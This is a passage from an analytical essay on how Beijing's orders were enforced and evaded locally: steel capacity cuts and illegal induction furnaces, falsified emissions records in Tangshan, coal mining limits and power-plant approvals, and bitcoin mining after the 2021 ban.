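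The steel order fits O'Brien and Li's finding that officials carry out orders when their superiors can count the results. Beijing counted capacity, and officials delivered cuts in capacity. An official who demolished a mill that was already idle met the target without putting anyone out of work.

### Huada and Anfeng

In November 2016, with the year's target already met, Premier Li Keqiang named two steel companies and said the State Council would send inspection teams, according to Argus' *China intensifies clampdown on steel capacity* (2016). Five weeks later Beijing published its punishments in two cases, Huada in Jiangsu province and Anfeng in Hebei, which the Chinese government's *Two steel producers punished for violating capacity cut rules* (2016) summarises.

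Huada, a small company, had illegally made as much as 175,000 tonnes of low-quality steel and sold it for 640 million yuan. After the violations became public in July 2016, the local authorities demolished its production lines. Inspectors then widened their search and found 63 substandard producers in ten cities. Their combined capacity was 12.33 million tonnes, more than a quarter of the national target for capacity cuts that year. The average producer could make about 196,000 tonnes, so Huada differed from the others mainly in being caught first.

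A steel mill of this size is harder to hide than a CFC-11 plant, which can fit in an unused room behind a seafood processor. The mill uses a lot of electricity and needs a steady stream of lorries to bring in scrap, so local officials can hardly have missed dozens of them. The State Council blamed gaps in supervision, weak execution and poor monitoring, which are less serious failings than collusion. It gave a demerit to Ma Qiulin, a vice-governor of Jiangsu, and held 111 officials accountable.

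Anfeng had built ironmaking plant illegally and produced iron and steel without permission. The Hebei government had neglected its duty to cut capacity and failed to file a required report to Beijing. Zhang Jiehui, a vice-governor, received a warning, and the State Council held 20 other officials accountable, or 27 according to the South China Morning Post's *Vice governors take rap for steel industry overcapacity*. The newspaper adds that Anfeng had to dismantle its blast furnaces smaller than 1,000 cubic metres. The industry's five-year plan treated only furnaces under 400 cubic metres as too small, so Anfeng lost equipment that a law-abiding mill could have kept.

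Although a demerit or a warning need not end a career, the punishments reached the second rank of provincial government over companies that few people outside their provinces had heard of. No county leader could have expected that from the earlier campaigns. Provinces had begun to react before the punishments came out. Within two weeks of Li's announcement, Jiangsu, Shandong and Sichuan were searching for illegal furnaces, and the city of Tangshan in Hebei had ordered them demolished immediately.

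### Seventeen years of bans

The main target of that hunt was induction-furnace steel (*ditiaogang*), which small operators make by melting scrap with an electric current. They have little control over the steel's composition, and builders may not know that the steel they use is substandard. China outlawed induction-furnace steel in 2000, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Illegal induction furnace closures bring upside to China steel outlook*. According to Tan, the furnaces could make an estimated 80 to 120 million tonnes a year by 2016, though there were no official figures because most operators were illegal.

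Tan describes how the induction furnaces survived. When Beijing ordered the closure of furnaces below a certain size, operators enlarged theirs. Some added processing equipment to impress inspectors but never ran it. Smaller operators took their furnaces apart before inspections and reassembled them afterwards. They also reportedly put forged labels on the steel, as the makers of CFC-11 did with their drums. They rarely issued invoices and kept few permanent staff, which saved them taxes and social security payments.

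The campaign of 2017 targeted the operators' supplies and money as well as their furnaces. *Timeline* (Tan 2017) gives the sequence. On 10 January the chairman of the steel association said that the central government wanted all of these furnaces gone by 30 June. Three days later the industry ministry prohibited companies from selling the operators scrap, their main raw material. On 19 January Beijing told each province to search for illegal steelmakers and report their names. In February the planning commission and four other agencies barred banks from lending to the operators. That month a Jiangsu company, Hongtai, sealed ten furnaces with a capacity of 2 million tonnes and promised to dismantle them.

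Before the lists, a local official who had ignored a furnace could claim he didn't know about it. Now he had to either list it or leave it off, and inspectors could later use the omission against him. The punishments in Jiangsu and Hebei made that a serious risk.

By the middle of 2017 China had closed more than 600 companies with a combined capacity of 120 million tonnes, according to a Xinhua report in Beijing Review, *Illegal Steel Production Shut Down in China to Relieve Overcapacity*. That is an average of about 200,000 tonnes each, close to the average in Jiangsu. Engineering News' *China govt curbs drop avg daily steel output to 12-mth low* puts the total capacity at up to 140 million tonnes. Estimates of these companies' output in 2016 range from 30 million to 60 million tonnes, so they were running at between roughly a fifth and a half of capacity.

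None of the induction furnace capacity seems to have counted toward the 2016 target. Fastmarkets' *2017 REVIEW* (2017) counts only the official cuts, 65 million tonnes in 2016 and 50 million in 2017, as 76.7 percent of a planned 150 million. In six months, inspectors removed more capacity that was missing from the official statistics than the official programme had removed in two years.

This ban worked after so many failures partly because of fear of punishment, but also because local governments had less to lose than they did with a large mill like those in the official programme. A furnace that issued no invoices paid little tax, and its workers could be gone in a week. The legal steelmakers wanted the furnaces closed because they would gain the customers. Their profit margins widened as prices rose, to as much as 500 or 600 yuan a tonne for makers of flat steel.

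### Furnaces that came back

Some operators kept running their furnaces or soon restarted them. State Council inspectors found in July 2017 that two mills in Tianjin had never stopped and that a company in Xiangyin county, Hunan, had restarted three of its eight furnaces, which it had supposedly been forced to dismantle. Both places had reported progress before the inspectors came. Tianjin punished 12 officials, spent a week checking 466 furnaces at 236 companies, and announced that it had found no more illegal steel. Hunan punished some county officials, and police detained company staff. Kallanish's *Hunan details mislabelled steel capacity closures for 2017* (2018) reports that Hunan had closed 3.45 million tonnes of capacity by the end of the year, 300,000 more than its mid-year count. If the mid-year count covered everything the province knew about, the province had missed nearly a tenth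 of the total.

Within weeks of the deadline, a county in Ningxia, in the north-west, was helping to create new steel capacity. According to a circular from the planning commission, the industry bureau of Pingluo county registered a ferroalloy company's project in August 2017. Its stated purpose was to make better use of slag and waste gas, but the plans also included a converter and casting machines to turn the company's by-product iron into steel billets. The company started building ten days later, without the required environmental, safety and energy approvals and without retiring any old steel capacity. The county stopped the work only in April 2018, a week after a member of the public had reported it to the region. The company had spent 199 million yuan and largely finished the building's frame, but had not made any steel.

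Companies could also keep induction furnaces legally. In February 2017 the steel association published a list of permitted uses, which included casting and stainless steel. Three years later, the Chinese government's *2020年钢铁化解过剩产能工作要点* (2020), its annual work plan for steel, still required local authorities to end the illegal use of induction furnaces for stainless and tool steel by December. It also required provinces to stop the old substandard producers from returning. These orders suggest that some producers evaded the ban, but none of the later evidence points to a revival close to the scale of 2016.

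### Why official output rose

China's official steel output rose in 2017, when the induction furnaces closed. Kallanish's *MIIT* (2018) puts it at 832 million tonnes, 5.7 percent more than in 2016. (It is only 2.9 percent more than the 808 million tonnes first published for 2016, so statisticians had presumably lowered that figure.) The industry ministry nevertheless thought that true output had fallen.

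The ministry's reasoning depends on steel that the statistics had left out. China's steel associations and ministries did not count the induction furnaces' output or the scrap they used, which recyclers estimated at around 60 million tonnes in 2016, according to Recycling Today. When the furnaces closed, builders still needed steel and bought it from companies that reported their output. An analyst quoted by Engineering News said legal electric furnaces had replaced the illegal ones and brought this production into the official figures. Large mills also made more as prices rose. Output at the steel association's members rose 6.8 percent in the first seven months, according to CGTN's *China's steel output to rise 3-5% in 2017 despite plant closures* (2017).

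SteelOrbis' *WSD Strategic Insights CI* (2017) suggests that induction furnaces could have made 60 million tonnes of unreported steel in 2016 and 20 million in the first half of 2017.

| Steel output (million tonnes) | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 808 | 832 |
| Unreported, from induction furnaces | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 868 | 852 |

On these numbers, total output fell by about 2 percent while official output rose by 3 percent. But Tan's lowest estimate for the furnaces in 2016 is 30 million tonnes, which would put that year's total at 838 million. If the furnaces then made 6 million tonnes in 2017 before they closed, total output didn't fall, so the ministry's claim is plausible but not certain. Either way, the official figures were a poor guide to enforcement, because they made the closures of idle mills in 2016 look like a large cut in production and the real crackdown in 2017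 look like a failure.

### Tangshan's production records

The induction furnaces had been missing from the statistics because their owners hid them. Tangshan's big mills are registered, well known and a short train ride from Beijing. The city made 144 million tonnes of steel in 2020, more than any other city in the world. The mills had to reduce production on days of heavy smog, and the authorities relied partly on the mills' own records to check that they did.

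On 11 March 2021 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, arrived in Tangshan unannounced. *Enterprises probed in pollution complaint* (Zhao, 2021) reports that his team found four mills that had not cut emissions as ordered and had fabricated or deleted production records. One belonged to HBIS Group, one of the country's largest steelmakers. Some companies warned one another and deleted records during the inspection, according to SMM's *Chinas environmental body urges stricter enforcements of emergency emission reduction measures*. Local authorities suspended the four mills' discharge permits and detained managers. The city then ordered 23 mills to cut emissions by more than 30 percent by the end of the year, according to S&P Global (2021).

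Criminal punishment reached more people in steel than in the foam case, which had produced a single ten-month sentence for a company's legal representative. In October 2021 thirteen people went on trial over false monitoring data from Songting, another Tangshan mill. Some of them worked for an outside monitoring company, according to Caixin's *Steel Company Employees Indicted for Falsifying Emissions Data* (2021). Courts eventually sentenced 47 people from four mills to between six and eighteen months in prison for interfering with monitoring devices in March 2021, according to *China jails almost 50 steel executives for faking emissions data*. Two of the companies also paid fines of 4 to 7 million yuan.

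Even so, in 2023 Huang's inspectors caught a steelmaker in Henan falsifying its production reports during heavy pollution, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's environment chief names and shames state-owned pollution cheats in snap inspection*. Beijing could punish this kind of fraud severely, but finding it had taken a visit by a minister. A private monitoring company had not prevented it at Songting, if the charges against the company's employees were true.

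### How swaps added capacity

A steelmaker could still build a new furnace if it retired enough old capacity. These capacity swaps began in 2014. Companies in the regions with the worst air had to retire 1.25 tonnes for each new tonne, and those elsewhere could swap one for one, according to *Can China's new steel capacity rules accelerate its green transition?* by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. Later revisions raised the ratios. On paper, every swap should have left China with the same capacity or less.

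But a company could retire a furnace that had not run for years. Suppose it gave up an idle furnace rated at 1.25 million tonnes and built a new one rated at 1 million. Official capacity would fall by 250,000 tonnes, but production could rise by a million. It could rise by even more if the company ran the new furnace above its rated capacity, since steelmakers told Zhang (2024), of S&P Global, that many mills can produce up to 150 percent of their design capacity. The swap rules then in force excluded induction furnaces, plant that companies had closed in return for subsidies, and the capacity of zombie firms that had not been restructured or liquidated, but they did not exclude idle furnaces at healthy companies.

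Zhang estimates that China's steelmaking capacity grew by 42 million tonnes in 2019 and by 15 million in 2020. Between the start of 2021 and August 2024, companies opened another 153 million tonnes and closed 133 million. At a ratio of 1.25 tonnes closed for each tonne opened, they should have closed 191 million. Some of the missing closures may have happened before 2021, but capacity still grew by about 77 million tonnes over the three periods combined, two thirds of what the government said it had cut in 2016 and 2017. The two totals rest on different methods, so the comparison is approximate.

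Local governments had little reason to object, because a new mill brought investment and jobs. CREA also sees a conflict between Beijing, which wants less pollution, and local officials, who want growth. In Handan, Hebei, a steelmaker demolished a blast furnace in 2021 and then built another, with a capacity of 1.2 million tonnes a year, without passing the energy or environmental assessments. Central inspectors accused the city of blatantly launching new steel projects (Hou, 2022, *Local government failings lead to smokestack violations in Hebei*).

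The industry ministry suspended new swaps on 23 August 2024, blaming poor implementation and supervision, according to Asian Metal's *China suspends steel capacity replacement plans* (2024). By then companies already planned to build another 201 million tonnes of new steelmaking plant by the end of 2026, though some of Zhang's sources doubted they would build it all. Those sources put total capacity at 1.25 to 1.3 billion tonnes. China had made 1.019 billion tonnes of steel in 2023, so at least 230 million tonnes of capacity was surplus, eight years after the order to remove it.

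New rules in May 2026 require companies to retire 1.5 tonnes of capacity for each new tonne anywhere in the country, or 1.25 in a merger, and the ministry has tightened oversight of idle, split and repeatedly traded quotas, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Steel Capacity Swap Rules as Profits Shrink* (2026). CREA reports that long-idle furnaces no longer count towards the retired capacity. Trading capacity between separate companies will end after two years, according to SteelOrbis' *China's MIIT issues more strict capacity replacement policy for steel industry* (2026).

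An early example is a plan that Shandong published for comment in November 2026. SteelOrbis' *Shandong Iron and Steel's Rizhao Phase II capacity replacement plan announced* (2026) lists new ironmaking and steelmaking plant with a combined capacity of 5.57 million tonnes. At a ratio of 1.5 to 1, this requires 8.355 million tonnes of closures. The plants listed for closure total 10.23 million tonnes, and the extra 1.875 million is held in reserve, which would allow another 1.25 million tonnes of new plant later. If the old furnaces were working until recently, the swap will bring a real reduction.

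Enforcement still depends on local governments that want the mills. In December 2025, central inspectors again singled out Tangshan for illegal steel projects and added capacity, according to GMT8 Press' *The Central Ecological Environment Protection Supervision has released environmental issues* (2025). In May 2026, Hebei began paying rewards to people who report illegal capacity. The province passes each report to the local government, which investigates the mill and handles the reward, according to Mysteel's *Hebei launches whistleblower reward scheme targeting illegal steel capacity additions* (2026). If a county had protected a mill, an informant would have to rely on that same county to act against it.

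### Limits on output

Since 2021 Beijing has also tried to limit how much steel mills produce, a target that is harder to meet by closing idle furnaces. Output fell by 4.4 percent in 2025, to 961 million tonnes, according to SteelOrbis' *CISA Çin çelik sektöründe kapasite kontrolünün sıkılaştırılacağı sinyalini verdi* (2026). Weak demand, largely from the property slump, could explain the whole fall, even if the government's limits had no effect. China's own use of steel fell by 7.1 percent, to 829 million tonnes. Domestic use therefore dropped by about 63 million tonnes while output dropped by about 44 million, and exports reached a record.

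Tangshan's mills falsified their records in March 2021, just after a year of record steel production. In July 2026 they reportedly received another notice, to cut blast-furnace output by 20 percent for four and a half days. *Tangshan announces short-term steel production cuts* (Ouyang, 2026) reports that some steelmakers had already shut equipment for maintenance that month to reduce their losses. Steel prices fell slightly on the day the news came out.

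## Coal: the mining cuts of 2016 and the power-plant permits

In February 2016 the State Council ordered cuts in both steel and coal capacity. It also limited the coal mines that stayed open to 276 working days a year, down from 330. Beijing suspended this limit for every mine at the end of October because coal was becoming scarce and expensive. By then the central government was asking for more coal, but a foreigner who saw mines working extra days that autumn could easily have mistaken it for disobedience.

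### The 276-day rule

Coal prices had been falling since 2013. In January 2016, only 10 of 265 mines surveyed in the three main coal provinces could make a profit on coal sent to the northern ports, according to a survey cited in *Unintended consequences of China's coal capacity cut policy* (Shi, Rioux and Galkin). The government planned to eliminate 500 million tonnes of yearly capacity within three to five years and to merge or restructure another 500 million, according to *Winners and Losers* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The two amounts together equalled about a quarter of what China mined in a year.

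In the short run, the day limit mattered much more than the closures. Cutting the working year from 330 days to 276 reduces a mine's working time by 16 percent, equivalent to about 690 million tonnes a year nationwide. The government reported closing 290 million tonnes of capacity in 2016, but Shi and colleagues count only 43 percent of that, about 125 million, because a survey of coal companies had found many idle mines and zombie firms among the closures. A province could meet a closure target by counting a mine that had already stopped, as provinces did in steel, but it could not meet the day limit this way because the limit applied to every working mine.

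Mines seem to have obeyed, at least for a while. National output fell by 9 percent in 2016, to 3.41 billion tonnes, and June's output was 16.6 percent lower than a year earlier, close to the cut that the limit called for. (These are official statistics, and a mine that worked extra days had reason to leave the extra coal out of its reports.)

Prices then rose much faster than the government had expected. The planning commission had prepared three responses tied to the price of power-station coal at Bohai Sea ports. Above 460 yuan a tonne, 53 mines would raise their combined output by 200,000 tonnes a day. Above 480 yuan, 66 mines would add 300,000, and above 500 yuan, 74 mines would add 500,000. The price passed all three thresholds so quickly that the commission had no time to respond. It began loosening the policy in September, with winter approaching, and dropped the day limit a month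 later.

The retreat continued in 2017, when the commission lowered its closure target from 250 million to 150 million tonnes. Regulators approved new mines and legalised 400 to 500 million tonnes of capacity that had been running without approval. By the end of July provinces had met 85 percent of the closure target, but forecasters expected the country's total capacity to grow by 200 million tonnes that year.

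In its 2019 order, *关于做好2019年重点领域化解过剩产能工作的通知*, China's planning commission, the National Development and Reform Commission, reported that 810 million tonnes of coal capacity had been closed since 2016 and declared the five-year target met two years early. In a 2020 plan, the Chinese government told provinces to re-inspect the closed mines so that the old capacity did not come back. The plan also let provinces take mines off the closure list, provided they still met their totals.

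### What full obedience would have done

Shi and colleagues used a computer model to estimate what would have happened if every mine had obeyed the 2016 cuts. The model covers 102 groups of producers in twelve regions and the railways, rivers and ports that connect them, and it calculates the cheapest way to meet a fixed demand for coal. They set demand and imports to 2016 levels, removed the 125 million tonnes of capacity that had actually been closed, and cut the remaining capacity by 16 percent.

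The model had no solution that used only coal. To get one, Shi and colleagues had to let power stations burn metallurgical coal, which normally goes to steelmakers, and replace some of the remaining coal with heavy fuel oil. They therefore call the policy technically infeasible. On the published figures for capacity and demand, China would have run short of coal at any price. They also ran the model with parts of the policy missing and with some mines not complying.

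| What the model assumes | Shortfall of power-station coal (million tonnes, adjusted for heat content) | Average coal price, compared with no policy |
|---|---|---|
| Closures only | 0 | +11% |
| Day limit only | 90 | +65% |
| Both, and every mine obeys | 125 | +138% |
| Both, but regions that import coal ignore the day limit | 77 | +60% |
| Both, but small mines ignore the day limit and provincial mines half obey it | 12 | +47% |
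| Both, but large efficient mines are exempt from the day limit | 0 | +20% |

The closures alone would have done little harm. The limit on working days caused the shortage, which would have been nine tenths smaller if small and provincial mines had disobeyed the limit. Zhang Xiaoqiang, a former deputy head of the planning commission, also said it had been wrong to close mines and limit working days at the same time.

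The 138 percent price rise is the model's estimate, not a measure of what buyers paid. Shi and colleagues had to assume a price for fuel oil, which comes to about 1,020 yuan for as much heat as a tonne of coal gives. The average coal price in the model is 998 yuan, so the result mostly reflects the oil price they assumed.

The estimated shortage also depends on the official statistics. If demand in 2016 was as high as in 2015, which is 4.7 percent more than Shi and colleagues assumed, the shortfall grows from 125 to 233 million tonnes. But the published capacity figures may have left out some of the unapproved capacity that Beijing legalised in 2017, in which case more coal was available than the model assumes. That coal would have come from mines that were already breaking the rules. Users also drew about 100 million tonnes from their stocks between January and October 2016, which could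 have filled much of the gap for one year but not for several.

Guizhou, in the south-west, was short of coal and had the second highest coal price in the country before the policy began. Its output surged in June 2016, when national output was falling steeply, and by December the provincial government was subsidising both its own mines and coal from other provinces. Guizhou would surely have been in more trouble with Beijing for letting its power stations run out of coal than for letting its miners work too many days, although Beijing could have treated the June surge as defiance.

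High prices gave every mine owner a reason to dig more, so those who ignored the limit were not necessarily thinking of the power supply. A count of violations in 2016 would still be a poor measure of how far local governments resisted Beijing, because some of the violations were needed to keep the country supplied.

### Who gained and who lost

Ge and colleagues compared coal companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges with companies in industries that have little to do with coal, before and after the policy. The coal companies' revenue and profits rose and their debts fell, relative to the others. They also cut jobs, total wages and investment. Listed companies are among the strongest in the industry, so this is little evidence about the small mines that closed. Coal prices were also much higher at the time, so power stations and other customers presumably paid for some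 of the gains.

Ge and colleagues studied the costs by using a national household survey to compare cities where mines had closed or cut capacity with cities where none had. Overall employment stayed steady because people left mining for shops and real estate, but incomes fell. Residents worried more about unemployment, and more of them divorced. The losses fell mainly on people aged 35 and over and on those with no more than a senior high school education. Property crime also rose, according to court records.

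These effects were strongest where private companies owned a larger share of the affected mines. About 77 percent of the affected mines were not state-owned, but the government's resettlement money went mostly to workers at state companies. Coal executives calculated that an equal split among all laid-off workers would have given each only about 55,000 yuan. A county with private mines therefore had good reason to resist, since it had more to lose and could expect less help. Ge and colleagues did not measure resistance, but they found that the number of small mines fell sharply after 2016 while the number of large ones stayed about the same, so Beijing was able to close small mines even where the closures hurt the local economy.

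### Power-plant permits

China approved too many coal power stations, and this didn't require anyone to disobey an order. Until late 2014, most projects needed approval from the central government, which could take years. On 31 October 2014, the State Council gave the provinces the power to approve projects, to make the process easier for business. Within ten months, the central government's share of newly approved capacity had dropped from about 85 percent to zero.

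In *Why Has China Overinvested in Coal Power?*, Ren, Branstetter and colleagues (2019) compared coal-power approvals in the 17 months before and after final approval moved from the centre to the provinces, using records from June 2013 to March 2016. Governments approved 56 projects with a capacity of 57 gigawatts (GW) before the change and 253 projects with 240 GW after it. The later total was equal to more than a quarter of China's coal-power capacity in 2015. In a sample of 171 projects, provinces gave final approval in less than half the time the centre had taken.

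Some of this boom would probably have happened anyway. Coal was getting cheaper and the government-set price of electricity was slow to follow, so power stations earned more on each unit they sold. After adjusting for this and for power stations' running hours, Ren and colleagues still found that governments approved about three times as much capacity under the new system. But every province switched at the same time, so there was no province still under the old rules to compare with, and anything else that changed across China that winter could have affected the result.

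The differences between provinces are more convincing. Before the change, provinces with big coal industries did not get more power stations approved than their other characteristics would predict. Afterwards, each additional million tonnes of coal that a province mined per month went with about 15 megawatts more approved capacity per month. An average province mined about 10 million tonnes a month, which gives:

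*15 MW × 10 × 12 months × 30 provinces = 54,000 MW, or 54 GW*

That is about a quarter of what China approved in 2015. Building a power station raised a province's growth figures, and running it created demand for coal from local mines. Provincial leaders needed growth to win promotion, so they had reason to approve projects the country did not need.

Companies had little reason to hold back either. Regulators fixed the price of electricity and divided operating hours roughly equally among a province's coal plants, so a new plant took some of its hours from existing ones. One power-station executive told Ren and colleagues that if his company did not build, others would. Slow approval in Beijing had limited construction. Average operating hours across China's power stations fell by almost 30 percent between 2005 and 2015, and in 2016 grid operators turned away about 17 percent of the country's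 wind power and 20 percent of its solar power.

Beijing began to intervene in March 2016, less than a year and a half after giving up control. Over eighteen months it issued seven notices that cancelled or suspended up to 90 GW of projects. Even if all of those were among the 240 GW approved since the change, about 150 GW could still go ahead. Suspended projects can also restart, and Ren and colleagues do not track how many of the projects companies finished. By 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission counted a little over 20 GW of outdated coal plant closed since 2016, far less than the provinces had approved.

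The provinces had only used authority that Beijing gave them. Beijing's mistake was to let the governments that gained from new power stations decide how many to build.

### Orders to dig more, then less, then more

By the autumn of 2021 China was rationing electricity, and the government wanted as much coal as it could get. Shanxi province urged 51 mines that had met their annual targets by August to keep producing (Liu, 2021, *Coal output hiked to address power shortfalls*). Officials in Inner Mongolia told more than 70 mines to raise output by nearly 100 million tonnes (South China Morning Post, *China power crisis forces ‘serious’ Beijing to order top coal producer*). The mine-safety agency itself had a list of 153 mines that were to add 220 million tonnes of annual capacity (Hellenic Shipping News, *China to further release coal production capacity*).

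Four years later, China had too much coal again. It had mined nearly 5 billion tonnes in 2024, and prices had dropped to a four-year low. In July 2025 the National Energy Administration began inspecting mines in eight provinces and regions that produce more than 90 percent of the country's coal, according to *China launches inspections to halt excessive coal production*. A mine that had produced more than 110 percent of its licensed capacity in the first half of the year could be suspended.

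Inner Mongolia, the largest producer, found 15 such mines, all in the city of Ordos, and ordered them to stop until they passed a safety inspection. Reuters' *China's Inner Mongolia halts coal mines for exceeding output plans, document shows* (2025) reports that by mid-September five had received suspensions of only five to seven days, and four mines had already resumed normal production. A mine that runs 10 percent over its limit for half a year digs about 18 extra days' worth of coal. Unless they also paid large fines, the owners gained more from the extra coal than they lost during the suspension. Beijing had asked local authorities to report on their own mines, so the true number may have been higher than 15.

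The checks had some effect. In late July Mysteel's *Impact of overmining crackdown on China's coking coal supply limited so far* (2025) reported little change, but a month later the consultancy found that 54 of the 153 coking-coal mines it surveyed in Shanxi had stopped or were cutting production, according to Reuters' *China is capping coal production to support prices* (2025). National output grew 5.4 percent in the first half of the year but fell 3.8 percent in July, S&P Global reports. Heavy rain contributed to the fall, and analysts thought officials also wanted to avoid an accident before a military parade in Beijing on 3 September. In September output was only 1.8 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Energy Production in September 2025* (2025).

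A gas explosion that killed at least 82 people at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi on 22 May 2026 brought a much larger fall. KNBA's *Deadliest coal mine explosion in China in years kills at least 82* (2026) reports that the mine had been on a national list of disaster-prone mines since 2024, and that its blueprints did not match its real layout, which hampered the rescue. Investigators soon found unmarked tunnels and false doors, according to Shafaqna's *Preliminary investigation of China's deadly mining disaster* (2026). There is no evidence that Liushenyu exceeded its licensed output, but an inspector who relies on a mine's own maps and reports could easily miss coal from an unmapped tunnel.

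Safety inspections followed, and China's coal output in June was 9.7 percent lower than a year earlier, the largest fall since 2016, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026) reports that in July the authorities were investigating the top mine-safety official of a major coal region for corruption. In August the government published a plan to phase out outdated mines and concentrate production in large ones by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China eyes modern coal industry by 2030 for secure, green energy mix* (2026). Xinhua reported that in September three central agencies told the coal provinces to restart mines and restore output if it was safe to do so, and promised to release reserve capacity when needed.

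A mine owner who has been in business since 2016 has therefore seen Beijing limit working days, lift the limit, demand extra coal, punish mines for producing extra, and then ask for more again. Shi and colleagues point out that companies may put off leaving a market if they expect the government to push prices back up. An owner with an unapproved mine who held out until 2017 had a fair chance of getting it legalised. It is hard to know how many owners or county officials were waiting for the policy to change, and many small mines closed for good. But delay was a sensible response to an order that Beijing might soon reverse. Foam makers could not expect a similar reversal on CFC-11, because no shortage was likely to make Beijing allow it again.

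## Bitcoin mining after the 2021 ban

Coal producers had learned that Beijing might reverse an order within months. Bitcoin miners have had less reason to expect a reversal, because the government banned mining in 2021 and was still closing sites in 2025. Miners also run computer chips day and night, so their equipment is more like an AI developer's than a steel mill's is.

In bitcoin mining, computers compete to guess a number that fits the next batch of transactions, and the owner of the first machine to find one earns newly created bitcoin. Each guess has the same small chance of winning, so a miner's profit depends on how many guesses the machines make per second (the hashrate) and the price of electricity.

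### The ban

Cheap electricity and easy access to hardware had drawn miners to China. Dialogue Earth reports that miners there supplied more than 71 percent of the world's hashrate between September 2019 and April 2020. Beijing had already driven cryptocurrency exchanges out of the country in a crackdown that began in 2017, according to the South China Morning Post.

In late May 2021 Vice Premier Liu He said that the authorities would act against bitcoin mining and trading. Xinjiang and Qinghai were among the first to order local operators to comply, in early June, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. In September Beijing banned all cryptocurrency transactions and mining. The central bank's reason, as quoted by the website Verdict, was that the business "seriously endangers the safety of people's assets". This reason supports a ban on trading better than a ban on mining. Electricity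 probably mattered too, since China was rationing it by that autumn.

### A reading of zero

The best-known estimates of where mining takes place come from the University of Cambridge. Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power, or hashrate, and shares out the rewards. The pool can see the internet address each miner connects from. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that three or four pools added up their members' hashrate by country and sent Cambridge the totals. These pools covered 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, and Cambridge assumed that the rest was spread across countries in the same way.

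Rauchs (2021) pointed out in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share of Bitcoin mining was falling even before the crackdown. It was down to 46 percent by April 2021 and was zero in July and August. Mathis (2021) wrote in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining in China. In September the share jumped to 22.3 percent, or about 30 exahashes per second (EH/s; one exahash is a quintillion guesses).

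Miners could not have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) concludes that many probably kept working through the summer while making their connections appear to come from abroad. The longer connection costs miners some revenue, so they seem to have gone back to connecting from inside China once the first shock had passed. Miners had disguised their locations before. Cambridge's figures showed Germany and Ireland with a combined 5 percent of world mining, though the centre knew of no significant mining in either country.

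Concealment can't explain the whole drop in Chinese mining, because false addresses don't change the world total. That total, which can be estimated from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021. It didn't return to near its level before the ban until December, when it reached 194 EH/s. American machines averaged 26 EH/s in June. If the 30 EH/s that reappeared in China in September had all been running on 27 June, almost nothing would have been left for the rest of the world, including Kazakhstan, Russia and Canada. One-day figures are noisy, but a good part of the Chinese industry must have switched off, and some of it later switched back on.

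Cambridge has not updated its map since January 2022. It surveyed mining companies in 2024, and the 49 that replied had 48 percent of the world's hashrate, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). None reported any mining in China, although the questionnaire was available in Chinese. A company that mines illegally has little reason to report it in a survey, so this second zero is even weaker evidence than the first that mining in China had stopped.

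The newest estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, which runs a mining pool and sells mining machines and the software that controls them. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes its method as a weighted blend of data on mining pools, the trade in mining machines and use of the control software. The trade data help because miners who disguise their internet addresses still have to buy machines. But buyers can resell the machines, so these estimates are rough too.

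| | China's share of world hashrate | EH/s | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 to April 2020 | over 71% | | pools' internet addresses |
| April 2021 | 46% | | same |
| July and August 2021 | 0 | 0 | same |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | same |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 | same |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | blend |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | blend |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | blend |

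The 145 EH/s is from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). Inspectors seem to have caused the drop that followed. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, reports that about 400,000 machines went offline in Xinjiang in December 2025, though he doesn't explain how officials found them. China's hashrate fell by 14 percent that quarter while the world total rose. Philpot's claim that enforcement in Xinjiang also caused the smaller decline since then is less convincing. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, China's hashrate fell by only 8 percent, while the world total fell by 12 percent because bitcoin had lost about half its value.

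If the 400,000 machines account for the whole loss of 20 EH/s, each made about 50 trillion guesses a second, roughly a fifth of what a recent model can do. Losing old machines in a raid costs little, and they are worth running for someone with very cheap power. If China's remaining machines are similar, there are more than two million of them.

### Xiao Yi's supercomputing centre

Xiao Yi was the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, from 2015 until May 2021. In 2017 he led a delegation to Germany and arranged a $1.69 billion deal for a "supercomputer" service centre, according to TechNode (2021). The partners were the city's high-tech zone, the German company Genesis Mining and a local firm, Chuangshiji. The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021) reports that Genesis Mining was to supply the machines, Chuangshiji would build and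 run the site, and the city would provide land, resources and political support. The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive adds that Xiao was accused of helping mining firms with public money, capital and electricity.

The city had the usual motives for local protectionism, because the company employed more than 1,000 people. On some days, seven or eight groups visited the company to learn from its success.

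In a later lawsuit, Genesis Mining demanded the return of 560,000 graphics cards and 60,580 Antminer S9s, machines built only for mining. An S9 draws about 1.35 kilowatts and a graphics card perhaps 100 to 200 watts, so running all the equipment at once would have taken roughly 140 to 190 megawatts. The local power supplier would almost certainly have noticed a load of that size.

Xiao disguised the business as a big-data and cloud-computing company. He told its managers to "put up a performance" when other officials visited, according to the South China Morning Post. Prosecutors also accused him of having government departments fabricate statistical reports, according to Coinlive. Beijing's reporting system missed the foam makers' CFC-11 because nobody had counted it, but in Fuzhou the people responsible for the count falsified it on their leader's orders.

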